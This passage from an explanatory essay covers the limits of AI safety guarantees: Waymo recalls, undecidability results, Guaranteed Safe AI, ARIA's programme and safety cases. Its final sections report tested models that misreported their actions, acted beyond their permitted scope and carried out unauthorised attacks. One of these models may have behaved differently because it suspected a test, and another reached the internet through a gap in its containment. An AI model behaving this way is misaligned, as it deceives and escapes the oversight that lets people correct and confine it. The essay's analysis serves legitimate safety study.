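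In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the company said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the repair failed.

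Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software repair, but the period after the repair was also much longer, so the repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents. If there were ten incidents in the two months before the repair and fifteen in the year after it, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen from five to 1.25. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rates because NHTSA marks the total as confidential in its filing, as the blog Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

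Austin's school district counted 19 violations in about the first three months of the school year and five in the next eight weeks, which included the winter holiday. This is consistent with some improvement, but the numbers are too small to rule out no change.

We can apply the rule of three to Waymo's claim about the months since March. In January the company said that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. If that means 2,000, then twenty school weeks without a failure would make 40,000 clean encounters and put the failure rate below about one in 13,000. But violations can go uncited if a bus has no camera or the police don't act on what it records. Waymo may also have changed the software again during those months, which would make the earlier weeks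 weaker evidence about the current version.

### Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers

An assistant police chief for the Austin district told Fox 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 citations to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo's 24 were a small part of the problem. He said about 98% of those cited in the first semester had not received a second citation, which suggested to him that people learn from a ticket and that Waymo had not.

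This comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because its cars together encounter school buses all the time, while a single driver may encounter one with a camera only occasionally and can avoid a second citation by luck. But all of Waymo's cars run the same software, so a successful repair should reach every one of them, whereas only the driver who gets a ticket learns from it.

A better comparison would use the rate of violations per encounter with a school bus. Waymo's 24 violations are about 0.3% of the 7,000 if both figures cover the same months, and about 0.7% of the total for those months if the 7,000 covers a full year. Waymo's cars pass school buses illegally less often per encounter than other vehicles only if they make up a larger share than this of the traffic that meets Austin's school buses. Without that share, neither the district's complaint nor the company's claim to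 outperform human drivers around school buses can be checked.

According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo says that overall its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer injuries to pedestrians. These figures depend on which human drivers Waymo chose for comparison, because crash rates differ between city streets and motorways and people don't report every minor crash.

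Good crash figures are compatible with the violations, because the cars kept monitoring for people while they passed the buses. A car can violate the specification "never pass a stopped school bus" and still meet "never hit a child". The figures also don't show that patching works. They compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, and a system could have been safer than human drivers from its first day without improving since. We would need to see the crash rate fall from one software release to the next on similar roads before crediting the repairs.

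### Repairs that keep the car away

Other recalls in 2026 concerned conditions unrelated to school buses. In May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, described cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed.

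Waymo first responded to both the flood and construction-zone problems by restricting where its cars could go. For floods, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. NHTSA recorded that every affected car had these changes by 20 April, while a full remedy was still in development. For construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving. When NHTSA acknowledged that recall, it noted that Waymo was still developing software to detect and avoid the zones.

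A restriction of this kind narrows the class of environments without changing the machine's responses. It can take effect quickly, and it covers every failure in the places it closes off, including those nobody has found. But the company has to recognise those places in advance, which is easier for a freeway than for a flooded area.

The flood restrictions soon proved too loose. In May, Waymo suspended service in Dallas and five other cities after videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta (Dallas Observer, *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*). Suspending service prevents the failure, but it makes the taxis useless, like the tank with a hole in the bottom.

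### A searching opponent and ordinary traffic

The Go results support Dennett on two of the three measures. After a repair and much more training, KataGo still had failing conditions, including one of a new kind, and researchers could still find them. This is evidence about one program, not proof about all of them, but Go was a favourable test for the defence because the rules never change, the whole board is visible, and every game has a clear result.

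The Waymo record is harder to interpret. The recalls show that new kinds of failure kept appearing after more than 100 million miles, and that an update meant as an improvement created one of them. This also fits Dennett's view that further conditions remain. But someone who believes in repair can accept all of this, because their claim is about how often the cars fail. The low crash figures are encouraging on that question and the school bus figures are incomplete, but neither shows the trend in failure rates that would settle it.

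Neither case should be used to predict the other. A 91% loss rate against a trained opponent doesn't mean that KataGo loses 91% of its games, and a robotaxi's failure rate in ordinary traffic doesn't predict how often someone who had studied the car could make it fail. A prankster or thief who wanted to stop a robotaxi would choose the conditions, so the rule of three would no longer apply.

The most useful data on the robotaxis would be the number of school bus encounters and violations under each software release, with a cause for each violation. If the violation rate fell with each release while the causes kept changing, patching would be working by the second measure but not the first. If the same causes kept coming back, the repairs would be at fault. The same records would show how many failures earlier updates caused, and so whether *r* is safely below 1.

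For KataGo, researchers would need to train new opponents against networks with successive amounts of repair, keeping the number of visits the same, and report how much computing time each opponent took to train. The two kinds of test can also be combined. A company could train simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to make its cars fail, within the limits of what real ones can do, and publish how the computing time needed to find a failure changes from one release to the next.

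## What can be guaranteed about general-purpose AI systems

The proof for the tank depended on two numbers that its designer knew in advance, the greatest inflow and the level at which water spills over. A general-purpose AI system is meant to act well on tasks and in settings that its designers did not list. If somebody asks an assistant to sort out their inbox, its designers don't know what the messages contain, who will write next, or which messages the owner would mind losing. So they can't fully write down either the environment class or the specification, both of which a conditional guarantee needs.

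The class of environments is hard to specify partly because the system changes it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will drift from those they tested.

The same paper illustrates the problem with the specification through the difficulty of formalising the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. Designers can substitute something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a system optimised to reduce complaints might do so by making it difficult to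 complain.

Even if somebody wrote down both halves, we would still need to check that the program satisfies the specification, and a theorem from 1953 limits how far we can automate that check.

### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program depend only on what it computes, not on how its code is written. Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program has it.

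Suppose a checker could read any program for the tank's computer and always report correctly whether the program will ever open the drain. We could use it to solve the halting problem. Take any program *M* and input *w*, and write a new program that first runs *M* on *w* with the drain kept shut, and then opens the drain. The new program opens the drain exactly when *M* halts on *w*, so we could use the checker to find out whether *M* halts on *w*. No procedure can do that for every *M* and *w*, so the checker can't exist.

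*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program *M* and input *w*, we could build a new program that runs *M* on *w* and then behaves like some program that has the property. If *M* never halts, the new program never produces anything. If a program that produces nothing lacks the property, the checker's answer would therefore reveal whether *M* halts, which no program can decide in every case. If a program that produces nothing has the property, we use an example that lacks it instead, and the answer "no" then means that *M* halts.

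The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, if a program contains no instruction that could open the drain, anyone can confirm this by reading it.

A checker can be built never to approve a harmful program if it is allowed to reject any program it can't verify. It will also reject some harmless programs, which programmers will have to rewrite in a form the checker can verify. Many compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already reject code in which they can't rule out certain errors.

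### Claims that alignment is undecidable

An AI system is aligned if it does what people intended, and several writers have used computability theory to argue that nobody can verify this. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the theory to whether an AI would harm people. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) applies it to alignment in general.

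Melo and colleagues assume there is a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They then suppose that a verifier can determine, for any AI and any judge, whether the AI will satisfy the judge on every input. But as in the proof about the halting problem, an adversarial AI could run the verifier on its own code and do the opposite of what the verifier predicts. This proves that no verifier can work for every AI and every judge.

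But a company that wants to verify its own assistant doesn't have to build the adversarial AI. Melo and colleagues accept this and stress that the result concerns an arbitrary AI. They conclude that developers should design systems to be provable from the start, instead of training them and then trying to verify them.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* makes a stronger claim, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways and that powerful models will therefore be unpredictable. One version of this is true. Even for a single universal machine, no procedure can predict, for every program we might put on its tape, whether it will halt. The same is true of an assistant that runs any code its users supply, with no limit on time or memory. But some of the assistant's behaviour may still be easy to predict. If its computer has no connection to the drain,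 it can't open the drain whatever code it runs, and if a timer cuts the power after an hour, it will stop.

Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through all their states. Melo and colleagues object that the checker would have to be much larger than the computer it checks, and that checking the checker would require an even larger one. This is a good objection to checking states one by one, but the proof about the tank did not require that.

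Limiting machines to finite memory doesn't solve the problem if they can be any size. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* appeals to a theorem of the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot, who showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular design.

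Even where a procedure exists, it may be too slow. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Such results also concern the hardest cases, which designers can try to avoid.

### Building from parts already proved correct

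Melo and colleagues propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there is no limit on how many we can build. Their main example is halting. Each layer of a standard neural network does a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a network with finitely many layers always halts.

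If the input has *L* bits, we could in principle run the network on all 2^*L* inputs and have the judge check each output. But a message of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 bits, which allows more than 10^2,400 inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The judge checks each output before the system releases it, and if the judge rejects the output, the system instead releases a standard reply that the judge is known to accept. The judge therefore accepts what the filtered system releases on every input, however badly the network inside it behaves.

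This guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. The filter also requires an acceptable reply to every input, though for a chatbot, declining to answer is usually acceptable.

The proposal can also fail when the system acts repeatedly. Suppose the judge approves any payment under £100. An agent running in a loop could make a thousand payments of just under £100 and nearly empty an account of £100,000, even though the judge approved each one. A judge that checked the whole history could detect this, but somebody would have to specify which histories are acceptable.

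Harmlessness is also harder to preserve than halting when components are combined. A component that reads private files and a component that posts text on the web may each be harmless alone, but together they can publish the files. The school bus fault in Waymo's cars also came from a combination of two features. Melo and colleagues require the methods of combination to preserve the desired property, but they show this only for halting.

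They also claim that once we know a system always halts, its other properties become decidable. This holds if there are finitely many possible inputs, but not in general. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run another program *M* for *n* steps, and output "unsafe" if *M* has halted by then and "safe" otherwise. This program halts for every *n*, but to decide whether it will ever output "unsafe", we would have to know whether *M* ever halts. So a designer who wants decidability has to limit the length of the inputs as well as the running time.

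Melo and colleagues suggest making an agent stop with either a counter that forces it into a final state or a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward. The counter works as long as the agent can't tamper with it. The penalty guarantees that the agent will stop only if the agent maximises reward minus penalty, which is the kind of property that needed verifying in the first place. They add that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned.

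### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper by 17 researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence, which anyone can check, that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world. In the earlier notation, the world model describes *E*, the specification is *S*, and the verifier establishes that *M* ‖ *e* ⊨ *S*.

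The paper's case for this approach is that tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users bypassed its precautions within a day.

The strongest kind of guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification in the model. A weaker kind is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Weaker still is an estimate of that limit which becomes accurate as the verifier does more computing. Dalrymple and colleagues also grade the three components by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

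| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
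| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

They hold that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 6 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but when it stops, nobody can tell how much it has covered. A level 8 verifier also gives a formula for how much remains unchecked.

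A world model at level 5 combined with a specification at level 7 would be the guarantee that Dennett said nobody could give, and the two doors rule it out. But level 5 is attainable if the specification concerns only the machine's own output. For example, Melo and colleagues describe a program that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If its last step changes any number below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, its output lies between 0 and 1 in every environment in which the computer works, but the estimate can still be wrong.

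Most useful specifications need a world model. A machine that makes DNA to order could provably refuse every sequence on a given list by comparing texts, but it would need a model of how molecules cause disease to refuse every sequence that might make people ill. Dalrymple and colleagues give both kinds of task as examples and expect the narrower one to be feasible much sooner. They also allow a system to combine models of different levels of rigor, for example a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher one of the people around it.

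### Whether anyone can model the world accurately enough

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework has "just moved" the problem "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. The same objection can be raised against any conditional guarantee. He would rather researchers spent their time working out what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply defending the position paper, counts the talk as one of the two most substantive criticisms so far.

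The objection can be extended to biology and medicine, which have no complete set of rules for calculating what a drug will do to a patient. Even with complete rules, we would need to know the state of the patient's cells. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this second point, noting that a perfect model of physics would not by itself tell us whether a molecule is toxic to humans.

Their first answer is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the verifier has proved the system safe in the model for *n* steps. Then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

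(1 − ε)^*n*

If ε, the probability of an error at each step, is one in a million, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, that probability falls to 37%. The proof is equally valid in both cases and can't establish ε, so somebody has to establish it another way. By the rule of three, supporting a value of one in a million through observation requires about three million steps without an error, and those steps must resemble the ones to come.

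A model can also list what a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier must then check every possibility, as the proof about the tank did for the inflow. The more the list includes, the less the machine may be able to do. For example, a delivery robot that has to be safe even when somebody dives under its wheels may have to stand still.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. If so, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The theorem about general agents supports part of this argument, since a competent agent must have learned how its environment works. However, ruling out every harm takes more knowledge than carrying out a plan, which requires only one method that works. The agent's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can read.

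Their last reply, which can be made for any written environment class, is that every method of making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model makes these explicit. This does not fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, who also objects to the effort involved. Whether a formal model is worth that effort probably depends on the task. It looks worthwhile for a lock or a DNA synthesiser with a fixed list, and much less so for an assistant that gives medical advice.

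### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice through a programme with £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, initially directed the programme. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its proposed actions.

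The plan has changed a good deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, reports that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

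Ammann also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA cancelled a planned call for projects that would apply AI to physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI, assuming that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. It now considers that assumption false.

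By late 2026 the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. In an earlier project, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply business and built a library of mathematical models of their supply chains. The tools are still in development, and the programme ends in late 2027.

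The new projects seek guarantees mainly for what AI systems produce, such as code, and less for the systems themselves. This makes the task easier, because software can have a narrow specification even if the AI that wrote it has none. If an AI writes a firewall along with a proof that the firewall blocks unauthorised connections, a small, trusted program can check the proof, so people can rely on the result without knowing whether the AI is aligned.

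There is some evidence that verified software resists attack in practice. In an earlier American military programme, attackers tried at length to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood them. But the work needed to verify software has grown steeply with its size, and the ARIA projects are testing whether AI can change that. People will still have to check the specification and the assumptions, which Ammann expects to need more human attention as machines take over the proving.

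### What a safety case claims

Developers of general-purpose systems mostly rely on tests and safeguards instead of proofs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Lehane said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) that OpenAI wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory for sufficiently capable systems.

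A developer can gather its evidence in a safety case, a document that engineers in other industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for advanced AI, describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The context corresponds to the environment class, but "acceptably safe" allows some failures, so a single failure need not refute the claim.

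Suppose a company wants to argue that its email assistant is acceptably safe in an office. It might make three claims: the assistant can't send a message outside the office without a person's approval, a monitor catches nearly all attempts to mislead that person, and the tests of the monitor resemble ordinary use. The company might prove the first claim about its software and support the second with test results, but the third is a judgement. Unlike a proof from true premises, a safety case can reach a false conclusion even when all its evidence is accurate, for example if users behave in a way nobody tested.

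Combining evidence can also hide an assumption that failures are independent. If two monitors each miss one attempt in 100, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. But if both miss the same attempts, together they still miss one in 100. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation, which also assumes independence. They want safety cases too, but with quantitative guarantees that a regulator could compare with a stated level of acceptable risk.

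One way to argue that an AI system is safe is to show that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about cyberattacks for its most capable models. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company announced in early September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools, it could find and exploit new weaknesses in secure systems without human help. A safety case for such a model has to show that the model won't misuse this ability or that something will stop it from doing so.

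### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

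The model had also improved at finishing difficult tasks, which earlier models sometimes abandoned. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it work through obstacles. The wasp's designer faced the same trade-off between persisting and knowing when to stop. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse at staying within limits.

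Telling a general-purpose system to stay within the scope its user authorises for each task spares the designers from listing the tasks, but the system still has to interpret what the user said. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated networks with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra carried on after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the scope and took it anyway, because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

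The model had been given the rule, so these failures were not caused by a lack of information about it. However, the institute noted that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation, which could have affected its behaviour. The 29.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would attack real systems. A good result would be unreliable for the same reason, since a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

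The internal tests gave OpenAI a reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but passing them would not have guaranteed that the model would stay within its scope. Developers can enforce part of that requirement from outside the model. An agent without the password to a bank account can't make payments from it, however it interprets its instructions, and engineers may be able to prove that the software protecting the password works. But this method can't ensure that an agent that needs the password makes only the payments its user would want.

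Even outside controls depend on their designers identifying every way out. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to have no internet access during training, reached a public chatbot through a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. Mint reports that a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.
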